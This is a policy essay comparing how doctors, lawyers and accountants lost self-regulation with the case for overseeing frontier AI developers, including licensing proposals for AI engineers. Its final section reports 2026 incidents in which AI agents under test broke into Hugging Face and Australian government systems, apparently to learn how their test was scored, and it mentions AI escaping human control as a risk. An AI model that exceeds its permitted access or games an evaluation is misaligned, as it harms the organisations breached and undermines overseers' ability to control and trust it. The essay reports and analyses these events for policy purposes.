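Pressure for a larger change came from competition policy. *Professionalism under the Legal Services Act 2007* (Boon, 2010) recounts that a royal commission recommended little change to the profession in 1979. But after solicitors lost their monopoly on conveyancing in 1987, their charges fell even before the newcomers were competing in earnest. Ministers saw this as proof that competition worked. In 1990 Parliament opened the higher courts to solicitors, despite bitter opposition from judges, and the Office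 of Fair Trading kept attacking restrictions that the lawyers could not justify.

The government asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, which rules would best promote "competition, innovation and the public consumer interest". His 2004 report criticised the number of complaints reaching the Law Society, its record in dealing with them and the confusing variety of procedures. He seriously considered replacing the professional bodies with one regulator, but recommended a public body to supervise them instead, because the existing system had produced a strong profession that mostly worked to high standards. The Legal Services Act became law in October 2007, and the supervising body gained its full powers in 2010.

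Paton counts the poor handling of complaints in England as a scandal, but it had gone on for decades, and Richard Abel had criticised it in the 1980s without much effect on ministers. It helped to end self-regulation only once a government that wanted more competition for other reasons took up the issue. A slow accumulation of ordinary complaints can therefore have the same effect as a scandal, but only if someone in government wants to use it.

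### The doctors' revolt of 1972

Parliament had reformed the GMC before, and in the opposite direction. Around 1970 the Council began charging doctors an annual fee to stay on the register. Many refused to pay because they had not elected most of its members. John Marks, who later chaired the council of the British Medical Association (BMA), recalls that many local BMA divisions demanded a GMC with a majority of directly elected doctors. By November 1972, an MP told the Commons, more than 5,000 doctors faced removal from the register over a £5 fee (Hansard, 1972). Days later the health secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, announced an inquiry under the physicist Alec Merrison. *Managing a Globalized Workforce within the National Boundaries of British Medicine, 1975* (2021) links the inquiry to a pledge a minister made in 1969, while the BMA and the GMC were quarrelling over the fee.

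Merrison's committee had eight lay members, including the chairman, and seven doctors, but it recommended a GMC that doctors would control. The Spectator (1976) gives the proposed numbers as 54 elected members, 34 nominated and 10 lay, which would give elected doctors a majority for the first time. *The Message from Merrison*, a 1975 editorial in the journal of the Royal College of General Practitioners, told doctors that if anything then went seriously wrong, "you will have only yourselves to blame". Parliament passed the necessary Act in 1978, and the reformed council took office the next year.

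The committee did find that the GMC had put patients at risk by letting its standards for some overseas doctors slip because the National Health Service needed staff. But the inquiry had been brought about by doctors who resented paying for a body they did not control, not by a group of injured patients, and its main remedies addressed those doctors' complaints. The committee also decided against a legal requirement to retest established doctors because it judged that nobody yet had a valid way to do it. Britain began regular checks on doctors in 2012.

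### North America

American doctors have kept most of their influence over licensing despite repeated scandals. State medical boards are public agencies whose members the governor usually appoints, so they do not meet Boon and Semple's strict test of self-regulation, but doctors hold most of the seats. In Texas the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch injured more than 30 patients between 2011 and 2013, and two of them died. Other surgeons complained to the Texas Medical Board in 2012, and it suspended his licence in June 2013. A jury convicted him in 2017, and he received a life sentence. Texas later tightened its checks on doctors' records in other states, but it kept a 19-member board with 12 doctors.

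Competition law posed the more direct legal threat to boards like this one, as it had in England. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The case did not arise from a patient's death, and the ruling applies to professional boards in every state.

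When the US Congress did act after a scandal, it acted quickly. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after a huge accounting fraud, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. According to Paton, the Act ended the accounting profession's self-regulation and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) direct responsibility for the conduct of lawyers who practise before it. Lawyers limited the Act's effect on their own profession. SEC staff wanted to require them to withdraw openly and alert the Commission if a client's misconduct continued, but the Commission never adopted the proposal. State courts and bars continued to discipline lawyers as before.

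Canadian law societies kept their powers too. In 2002 the Law Society of British Columbia discovered that one of its members, Martin Wirick, had misused money meant to pay off mortgages. Compensating the victims cost the profession tens of millions of dollars, but the province did not take regulation away from it. Ontario's government, unlike England's, expanded its law society's powers, giving it responsibility for paralegals in 2006, a year before the Legal Services Act. Paton found that candidates for the society's board still warned voters in 2007 about what had happened to lawyers in England and Australia. That December Canada's Competition Bureau criticised the professions' restrictive rules, but it could only make recommendations.

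British Columbia changed course later, and without a scandal like Bristol's. In 2018 its health minister ordered an inquiry into the dentists' regulator, mainly over how it governed itself. He chose Harry Cayton, who had run Britain's overseer of health regulators and so brought experience of the British reforms. The province's 2022 Health Professions and Occupations Act ended the election of board members by the professions and gave half the seats to the public. The government set 1 April 2026 as the date for it to take effect.

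A second British Columbia statute, the Legal Professions Act of May 2024, puts lawyers, notaries and paralegals under one regulator. Lawyers elect five of its 17 directors. The law society sued to have the Act struck down, arguing that it threatens lawyers' independence from the state, an argument that doctors and dentists could not make. When the case came to trial in October 2025, the government had not yet brought the Act's main provisions into force.

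### Paterson

Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the English Midlands, operated on patients who did not need surgery and left others with incomplete mastectomies. Colleagues raised concerns in 2003, but he went on operating until 2011, and the GMC suspended him in 2012. A jury convicted him in 2017 of wounding ten patients. In February 2020, an independent inquiry led by Graham James described the healthcare system as "dysfunctional at almost every level" in keeping patients safe.

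By then Britain had put most of the reforms that followed Bristol and Shipman into effect. The council above the regulators had existed since 2003, a separate inspectorate checked hospitals, and from 2009 half the GMC's members were lay people. Paterson's case is only a partial test of the reformed GMC, because he did most of his operations before 2009. It is a better test of the rest of the system, which failed for eight years. Managers in the hospitals where he worked had heard the concerns, but the regulators above them did little with what the hospitals knew. James asked the government to make patient safety the regulators' top priority and to have them work together properly.

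The government responded in December 2021 and created no new regulator, and there was no self-regulation left to abolish. The GMC is still under review. *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026), a UK government consultation paper from March, calls health regulation out of date and says that regulators struggle to protect the public quickly.

### How long it took

In the table, a case counts as a public scandal from the year it became a national political issue. Delays are differences between calendar years.

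| Case | First warning | Public scandal | Inquiry or review report | Statute | New body at work | Warning to scandal | Scandal to new body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMC and the fee dispute (Merrison) | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 1978 | 1979, doctors in control | 3 years | 7 years |
| Bristol | 1986 | 1998 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 12 years | 5 years |
| Shipman | 1998 | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | 2009 | 2 years | 9 years |
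| Bundaberg | 2003 | 2005 | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2 years | 5 years |
| English solicitors (Clementi) | Early 1980s | None on this scale | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | None | None; 6 years from report |
| Paterson | 2003 | 2017 | 2020 | None | None | 14 years | None |

The longest delays at Bristol and in Paterson's case came before the public knew anything. Hospital staff had the information but could not get anyone with power to act on it. After a scandal, a new body took between five and nine years to start work, and most of that time went on reviews, consultation and legislation. Parliament acted fastest after Bristol, taking one year, because ministers had designed the new council before Kennedy reported. Smith's reforms came only after another review and a White Paper. For American accountants, the statute came eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

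### What else a scandal needed

In every case someone had given a warning years before the government acted. An official review came before every reform in Britain and Australia, and before British Columbia's health statute. Congress acted without one in 2002, though it held hearings. The link between scandal and reform was much weaker. No great scandal prompted the Legal Services Act or British Columbia's statutes, and the Duntsch and Wirick scandals left their professions' regulators in place.

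The reviews also differed in their recommendations. Merrison gave doctors control of the GMC, Kennedy left them with it, and Smith wanted less change to its membership than ministers made. The outcome seems to depend a good deal on the complaint behind the review. Doctors got to vote for GMC members after they objected to a fee, while complaints from bereaved families led to lay members and a supervisor for the GMC.

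Having a reform plan before the scandal made a large difference. The NHS Plan had already outlined the council that Kennedy recommended, competition policy had targeted lawyers since the 1980s, and the Productivity Commission was at work before the Bundaberg story broke. *The regulation of healthcare professions and support workers in international context* goes further, treating the British medical scandals as having sharpened an attack that was already under way. It traces the attack to the counterculture's distrust of experts and later to free-market ideas, with a modernising government carrying out the reforms from the late 1990s. The Shipman reforms show that a plan can also come after the scandal, though in that case reform took several more years.

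A secure parliamentary majority also helped. The Acts of 2002, 2007 and 2008 all passed under Labour governments with comfortable majorities. The 1978 Act passed under a Labour government that had lost its majority, but it gave the doctors what they wanted. This evidence is limited, because the three later Acts came from one party in one decade and so are not independent tests. Australia's scheme is evidence against the pattern, since it needed the agreement of nine governments, none of which could outvote the others.

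Divisions within the profession probably made the 2008 Act easier to pass. On the day of Smith's fifth report, the BMA said that patients could and did still trust their doctors, according to 4NI's *Shipman inquiry recommends changes to GMC*. When the White Paper appeared, the BMA's chairman wrote that it swept away the principle of professionally led regulation (Johnson (2007), in *Will we be getting good doctors and safer patients?*). But the Royal College of General Practitioners supported the package within a day (Management in Practice, *RCGP response to new government white paper*, 2007), so ministers could say that they had doctors on their side. Given Labour's majority, they might well have won without the college. In 1972, by contrast, the BMA's members had pushed together, and they got most of what they asked for.

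These cases cannot show how likely a scandal is to end self-regulation, because writers on professional regulation mostly study places where the rules changed. When a government ignores a scandal, there is no new statute to write about. Texas and British Columbia are in the record because their scandals were spectacular. Many smaller scandals presumably ended with a doctor or lawyer losing a licence and no change to the regulator.

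## How AI developers differ from doctors and lawyers

Doctors and lawyers are licensed individuals, and most scandals in their professions concerned what a few people did to identifiable patients or clients. Frontier AI developers are companies that need no licence, and the harms people fear most from their models have not happened. Several of these differences matter less than they seem to, because medicine in 1858 and accountancy in 2001 were more like AI development than they are now. The difference in the kind of harm is harder to dismiss.

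### Companies without licences

When the GMC struck off one of its many thousands of doctors, the patients went to someone else. Only six companies signed the Accord. An order that stopped one of the leading developers from selling its models would cut off a large part of the market and send its customers to its rivals, so the decision would be political, which striking off a surgeon rarely was. Developers would also find it awkward to judge one another, since every judge would work for a competitor of the accused. But a regulator can watch six companies far more closely than the GMC could watch every doctor on its register. Having so few developers therefore weakens the case for self-regulation by peers and strengthens the case for outside supervision.

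Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared medicine with AI development and found that AI companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, and that nothing obliges them to put the public's interests above commercial ones. He concedes that hospitals also face commercial pressure, but under strict rules that protect patients.

A defender of the comparison can answer that organisations also caused many professional failures. Kennedy's panel blamed the Bristol hospital's culture and the lack of outside checks more than the GMC. Accountancy is an even closer parallel, because a few very large firms audited most big companies. In June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up its right to audit public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, by which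 time five large accounting firms had become four. The case shows that the authorities can put a dominant firm out of business, but it also gives them a reason to hesitate before doing so again.

No government issues a licence to train frontier models, so none can withdraw one. In medicine, the threat of losing the right to practise backed every milder measure, such as a warning or a restriction on practice. An AI developer that breaks a promise mainly risks its reputation, and Mittelstadt points out that this risk lasts only as long as the public remembers. American courts have not filled the gap, as they have "almost universally rejected" the idea of malpractice by software engineers, according to an essay in The Texas Lawbook.

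AI developers do not need a licence, but doctors in Britain had no national register either until Parliament created one in 1858. Governments license companies such as banks and drug makers, and could license AI developers too. AI is therefore at an earlier stage of the same history, though the lack of a licence makes reform harder. The 2008 Act changed who controlled an existing register, while a legislature that wanted to discipline AI developers would first have to create the power to do so.

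### Duties and victims

Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and Mittelstadt argues that AI development has no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first. The company that buys a system, the person who uses it and the person it affects may want different things. If a criminal uses a model to help empty someone's bank account, the victim has probably never dealt with the model's developer.

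This matters most for complaints. The GMC relied on them, and a family that complained in 1990 knew the surgeon's name. Chinmayi Sharma, a Fordham University law professor who proposed licensing AI engineers in a 2025 article, notes that people harmed by AI may never learn that AI was the cause. If they do, American courts require them to show a concrete injury of their own, and many harms are too diffuse to meet that requirement. Mittelstadt writes that investigators can rarely trace a fault to one member of a development team or one decision.

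Other professions also owe duties to people who never hired them. Investors, for example, rely on an auditor whom the company pays. Sharma recounts how American courts at first refused to let such third parties sue professionals for financial losses, fearing endless litigation, but later allowed it, partly to make accountants more careful. Patients could not always see what had gone wrong either. Parents at Bristol could not know how badly the hospital's results compared with others'. On both points AI developers differ from these professions in degree, but the difference affects the choice of remedy. A body that waited for complaints about AI, as the GMC waited for complaints about doctors, would miss even more than the GMC did, so AI oversight would have to rely more on inspection and compulsory reporting.

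### What counts as competent work

A committee judging a surgeon could ask other surgeons how a competent one would have operated, but nobody can yet say with much confidence how a competent developer would test for dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic gave the uncertainty of its own tests as one reason for rewriting its safety framework. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for the businesses that check AI systems, says that technical standards are still developing, so it is unclear what requirements the systems or their checkers should have to meet. It cites an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. It also warns that certifying methods now might suggest a consensus that does not exist.

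Without agreed standards, a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer had fallen short, and a developer could defend almost any choice as reasonable. This is a reason not to apply the disciplinary systems used for doctors and lawyers to AI developers unchanged.

AI's unsettled standards do not count against having a regulator, because medicine's standards were also unsettled when its regulators began. Sharma describes American medicine in the mid-1800s, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write and surgeons kept using instruments they had dropped. Parliament created the General Medical Council nine years before Joseph Lister published his work on antiseptic surgery. Even in the 1970s, Merrison's committee thought that nobody had a valid way to retest established doctors. Medical regulators worked with incomplete knowledge for more than a century, and part of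 their job was to raise the standard.

A better argument for treating AI as special is that companies hold much of the knowledge. According to Sharma, about half as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into universities in 2011, but by 2021 more than twice as many went into industry as into universities. The GMC could draw on universities and colleges that did not depend on the doctors it was judging, whereas an AI regulator would have to learn much of what it needed from the companies it regulated, or from people who had recently worked there. This gives developers a stronger version of the old claim that only experts can judge experts, and more chance to shape the rules in their own favour.

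### Harm that may happen only once

Professional failures were repeated, local and countable. Surgeons at Bristol performed the same kinds of operation for years, so Bolsin could compare their results with other hospitals'. Shipman killed so many patients that a neighbouring doctor noticed. Mittelstadt describes medical ethics as having developed through its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American laws on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. These reforms came too late for the victims, but there were still future patients to protect.

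Some of the harms that people fear from AI would leave no opportunity to learn from a scandal and reform. A model might help someone release an engineered disease that spreads worldwide, or a system might escape human control and be impossible to stop. Either event would do widespread, irreversible harm at once. If the catastrophe is the first clear evidence of the danger, inquiry and reform will come too late to prevent it. On this objection, the history still describes how governments behave, but society can't safely let the same thing happen with AI.

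The strength of the objection depends on how likely such events are, and informed people disagree widely about that. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Estimates in a 2022 forecasting tournament were lower. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but their estimates barely converged.

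Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise behind the higher estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. Society would then have time to notice problems and adapt. If they are right, the record of professional self-regulation is a much better guide, since the harms would mostly build up gradually.

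None of these estimates can be checked against past cases. The researchers who answered the survey may be good at building AI but no better than anyone else at predicting its effects, and a superforecaster's record on elections may be a poor guide to their accuracy on unprecedented events. But the objection holds even if the probability is low. Even 0.38% is about one chance in 260, a risk no engineer would accept for a bridge.

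The defender's better reply is that smaller failures may precede catastrophes. Fraud, bad medical advice and break-ins by AI agents, such as those of 2026, happen repeatedly and can be counted, so evidence about them can build up as it did about surgeons. Sharma points to airlines, which once kept safety incidents to themselves and now share them, so the industry learns from near misses as well as crashes. An AI industry that did the same might be warned in time. The disagreement is then about whether the small failures would resemble the worst ones closely enough for anyone to learn from them. The professions' record is only modestly reassuring, because people inside the hospital at Bristol had a decade of warnings and the operations continued.

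### Rivals abroad and the pace of change

A surgeon and a patient are in the same room, and so under the same law. A company can train a model in California and sell it to a hospital in Manchester, while its strongest competitor works in China under different rules. Developers can therefore argue that restraint at home only helps rivals abroad, and their governments may agree, especially if they want the same models for defence. Doctors' leaders had no such argument against striking off bad surgeons. This rivalry makes governments less likely to impose oversight on AI developers, or more likely to focus it on national security concerns such as model theft than on harm to ordinary users.

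Governments had their own interests in medicine too, such as finding staff for the National Health Service and keeping control of its hospitals. Medical regulation also failed across borders, since Patel and Neale both moved to countries that did not act on their records elsewhere. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) describes a later, partial remedy, an EU rule that requires certain regulators to tell their counterparts in other member states when they restrict a professional's right to practise. Such arrangements depend on governments that already trust one another. For AI, regulators in a large market can also set conditions for selling there, wherever the developer trained the model, as the EU has done.

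The pace of AI development is a more practical problem. In Britain and Australia, a new regulator started work between five and nine years after the scandal that prompted it. If ChatGPT's release in autumn 2022 had prompted a reform as fast as the quickest of these, the new regulator would still not have started work by the end of 2026. Anthropic alone released three versions of its largest model in 2025, in May, August and November.

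Even modest steps toward a profession are slow compared with AI development. In September 2025 the British government announced a consortium to prepare for a profession of AI assurance, whose members would check AI systems. The consortium launched the following June, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by techUK, a trade association that takes part in it. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of what information checkers need from their clients. By the time it finishes, developers will probably have replaced most of the models that were on sale when the government published its plan.

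Parliament never had to pass a new law for each new drug or operation, because it left medical standards to the GMC. A legislature could do the same for AI by setting up a regulator with power to update its own rules. The rules could then keep up with later changes in AI, but several generations of models would still be released and replaced before the regulator existed.

### Licensing the engineers

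AI has companies where medicine has licensed individuals, but a legislature could change that by licensing the people who build AI. Sharma proposes that American law require anyone who builds commercial AI products to have a licence. Her premise is that harmful AI results from engineers' decisions. Her main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of tools to diagnose patients and predict their outcomes. One review she cites examined 62 such models and found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals were already using some of the tools.

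She then argues that nobody else is well placed to prevent such errors. Companies gain from releasing products quickly, government agencies cannot hire enough experts or revise rules fast enough, and victims rarely win in court. Engineers have the knowledge, and she thinks many want to do good work but lack the standing to insist on it. A licence would give them that standing. Just as a hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients a day if the result would be malpractice, an AI company could not order a licensed engineer to skip safety work. Companies would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to ask for unsafe work. Engineers could also take their licences with them when they left to start a competitor.

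Sharma proposes a federal board with lay members that would decide what counts as AI engineering, set standards and discipline those who broke them. She would also hold whoever approved an AI product responsible for all of it, a rule she takes from civil engineering. After a walkway in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, the engineer in charge argued that each engineer on the project answered only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it.

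NiFhaolain and colleagues propose a narrower scheme in which only an "AI Architect" would need a licence, and certain AI systems could not go into use without that person's signature. The architect's legal duties would override the employer's instructions. The law would protect architects from dismissal for fulfilling those duties, and a court could strike off those who failed to do so. As a guide to which work should be regulated this way, they looked at the 229 regulated professions in Ireland and found that 69 must carry insurance against claims from people they harm. All 69 affect health, safety or people's rights, as AI does. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, made a broader proposal in the Law Gazette shortly after Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. They would regulate everyone paid to develop AI, whatever their job title, as Britain does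 with many roles in finance.

Software engineers have already debated whether they should be licensed. Texas became the first American state to license them in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). In May 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, decided not to support such schemes. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, gives as the main reason that no test could show that the people who passed it would write safe programs, and a licence would lead the public to believe that one could. The Texas scheme also applied to consultants but not to engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems. The only route to a licence was the general one for professional engineers, which tested every candidate on subjects outside software, according to Communications of the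 ACM.

A dedicated examination followed in 2013. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering examinations in the United States, had held it five times, for a total of 81 candidates, when it announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019. Most employers did not ask for the licence, so the low turnout illustrates Lester's point about voluntary schemes but is weak evidence about compulsory ones. Canada is a better test of how the industry reacts to compulsion, because the law there restricts the title "engineer". Taproot Edmonton's *Tech leaders seek easing of rules around 'software engineer' designation* (2022) reported that more than 60 people signed an open letter in October 2022 attacking Alberta's engineering regulator for insisting on what they called "onerous, restrictive, and unnecessary" certification. Alberta's government took the companies' side, but The Logic reported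 that Ontario's declined to.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that the law should treat an occupation as a profession when its work depends on personal judgement, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and is vital to society. Building AI clearly meets the second condition. On the first, he expects experts to agree on more of the technical choices as the field develops. He is unsure about the third, since society can still do without many AI services. For now he prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless.

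Choi and Sharma disagree most about what happens in court. A jury in a malpractice case asks whether a professional followed the accepted practice of the field, and may not decide for itself that the practice was unreasonable. Sharma counts this as a benefit because it protects careful engineers and leaves room for honest disagreement. When critics object that AI development has no standards, she replies that licensing would create them, much as it did in medicine. But engineers would write those standards, and as long as the standards were weak, the rule would protect engineers who followed them. Choi's strict liability avoids this problem, but it would hold developers liable even when they were careful.

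Sharma would also exempt research laboratories, arguing that they do not build products for the public, just as doctors who test treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. For frontier models, this could exempt the most dangerous stage. A developer trains and uses a new model internally before selling it, and during that time someone could steal the model or it could break into other systems. Sharma leaves the definition to her board and says that training models must count, so the board could draw the line differently. Canada's regulators have found such lines hard to draw. Engineers Canada's *Terms of Reference TF Software Engineering* (2023) asked a task force to work out which areas of software practice need a licence, long after the law had begun to restrict the title.

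Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, but he warned that professional ethics can turn attention to individual wrongdoers and away from organisations and business models. The professions' record supports this warning. Licensed doctors worked with the surgeons at Bristol and with Paterson, and several objected, but their licences did not give them the power to stop the operations. An engineer at an AI company would have less support than those doctors had, because there would be no established custom of refusing and the company could try to give the work to someone else.

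Sharma takes the danger of protectionism seriously. Doctors on American licensing boards have used their majorities to keep competitors out, and the boards often lack the money to discipline the doctors they license. She would give the AI board equal numbers of practising and non-practising members, subject it to antitrust law, fund it properly and perhaps leave enforcement to a separate agency such as the FTC. These are sensible measures, but together they would make the scheme look more like British medicine after 2009 than like the self-policing profession she says she wants.

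AI may also change what a licence means. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that professional licences certify human judgement while models already do part of the work, such as drafting a contract review or sorting possible diagnoses. One of its suggestions is a credential that makes its holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. This would make the lawyer or doctor who uses a model responsible, alongside or instead of the engineer who built it. The same question would arise about any licence for engineers who let models write their code.

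Turner and Goodman, like NiFhaolain and colleagues, say that companies should stay responsible alongside individuals. Turner and Goodman's model is British finance, where the authorities regulate both and can fine or ban either. Licensing engineers would add people with a legal duty to refuse, but the company would still decide whether to train a more powerful model.

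## What the AI incidents of 2026 have led to

In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems. Official inquiries followed, and by early December Australia had promised binding rules and a regulator to enforce them. But no legislature appears to have passed a law because of the break-ins. The main binding rules on developers, in the European Union and California, predate the incidents.

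### What happened

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The non-profit METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to work out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

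Another OpenAI agent had already entered Australian government systems in June. It was an unreleased model doing an internet research task, according to the *Terms of Reference* that Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued in September for a review of the incident. The agent reached a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and three other systems, according to Guardian reporting cited in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Bot Mutiny. OpenAI found out in August but told the government only in mid-September, in an email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details.

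On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

### Were these scandals?

The Medicare breach became a national political issue in September, so it counts as a scandal by the rule used for Bristol and Shipman. Its effects were far smaller than in those cases. Nobody died, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor". The delay angered ministers most. In a joint statement, they called the incident unacceptable and "the disclosure" inadequate. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by a news aggregator, adds that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company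 formally told the government.

The delay is the closest parallel to the professional cases, since at Bristol, too, people who knew about the danger did not tell those who could act. But OpenAI's delay lasted weeks after it found out, not years, and it did eventually report itself. Anthropic also disclosed its own breaches. These disclosures are to the companies' credit, but relying on them means that the public knows mainly about incidents that developers noticed and chose to reveal.

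People have described the same events in ways that suggest different remedies. OpenAI has said that the Australian breach was unintentional, while the government's statement referred to "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". Developers can fix the problem themselves if it was mainly a badly designed test, but the case for outside checks is stronger if the agents did things that their developer could neither prevent nor quickly detect. Neither description excuses the late notice, which was a human decision or oversight.

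The political effect is less disputable. The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) that global unease about advanced AI had grown after the string of hacking incidents.

### Who investigated, and with what powers

Bodies with very different powers have looked into the incidents.

| Inquiry | Who ran it | Power to compel evidence | What it could publish, or has published |
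|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | METR | None | Its own report, on 26 August |
| Parliamentary inquiry into AI, including a hearing on 6 October | Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Parliament's committees can summon witnesses and documents, but can hardly enforce a summons abroad | Public hearings, a letter to the prime minister and a final report |
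| Rapid Review of the Medicare breach | PM&C, with other government agencies | None mentioned in its terms of reference | 18 recommendations, but not the findings or the report |
| Probe of AI companies | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can demand documents and testimony | Normally little until it brings or settles a case |
| Probe of OpenAI over Hugging Face | Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican | A senator's request has no legal force unless a committee issues a subpoena | Whatever he chooses to release |

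METR's report gave the public the most detail about what the agents did. OpenAI and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own reports on the same day. METR does not work for OpenAI, but it had no legal power to demand records, so it depended on what the company let it see. The hospital under investigation in the Bristol inquiry could not have limited what the inquiry saw.

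The Australian committee was examining general AI policy when news of the Medicare breach arrived. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee for the agents' access to government websites. When the committee asked the federal police about the case, they replied that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. The GMC's reliance on complaints had a similar weakness.

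The Rapid Review was the only official inquiry set up specifically for the Medicare breach. PM&C led it, with help from Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber security agency) and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Its main task was to judge whether the government's own laws, procedures and information-sharing were adequate, so it was not set up to establish why OpenAI's model misbehaved. PM&C also asked it to consider what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents.

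The government published the review's terms of reference on 24 September and its recommendations on 10 November, less than seven weeks later. Kennedy's panel took three years to report on Bristol. But the reviewers were not independent. The agent had entered Services Australia's portal, and HeadTopics reports that the agency then took four days to investigate the breach and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate. Both agencies took part in the review, whereas no doctor from the Bristol hospital sat on Kennedy's panel. The review also recommended clearer rules on how agencies report such breaches.

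The government has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Publishing a list of weaknesses in government networks could help another attacker, but it is harder to see why national security would require withholding the dates on which OpenAI and officials learned of the breach. Marles said the report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", but nobody outside the government can check this.

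In the United States, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the probe had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may not have caused it. Senator Hawley's probe, which Axios reported in September, is more clearly linked to the attack because it is about the attack itself. The FTC has more power than Hawley because it can take companies to court for deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly, but a company that accidentally hacks another business has not necessarily deceived its own customers or treated them unfairly.

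### Australia's proposal

On 10 November, the day it released the recommendations, the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security rules for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

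- maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

Most of this resembles what developers have already promised voluntarily, in Seoul and elsewhere, but a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that broke the rules. The Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise and, according to Information Age, carry out the independent assessments. If Parliament agrees, a developer that refused outside testing would face a penalty, whereas under the American scheme it can decline.

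The proposal does not yet have a draft bill, a start date or a penalty amount. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not said how it will define a frontier AI company, what will count as a serious risk or a notifiable incident, or how quickly "rapidly" is. These choices matter because a law that covered only released models, for example, would miss the one that entered the Medicare portal. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue", but the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

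The review also suggested changes to the criminal law. Officials are to consider penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, and a "failure to prevent" offence that would apply when a company's model causes harm the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

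Such an offence would address a problem in the Medicare case, where an agent cannot be guilty of a crime and prosecutors may struggle to show that any person intended one. But a court would have to decide which steps were reasonable, and developers have no settled standard of competent testing that it could use. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, and Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the company would have broken the proposed laws. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

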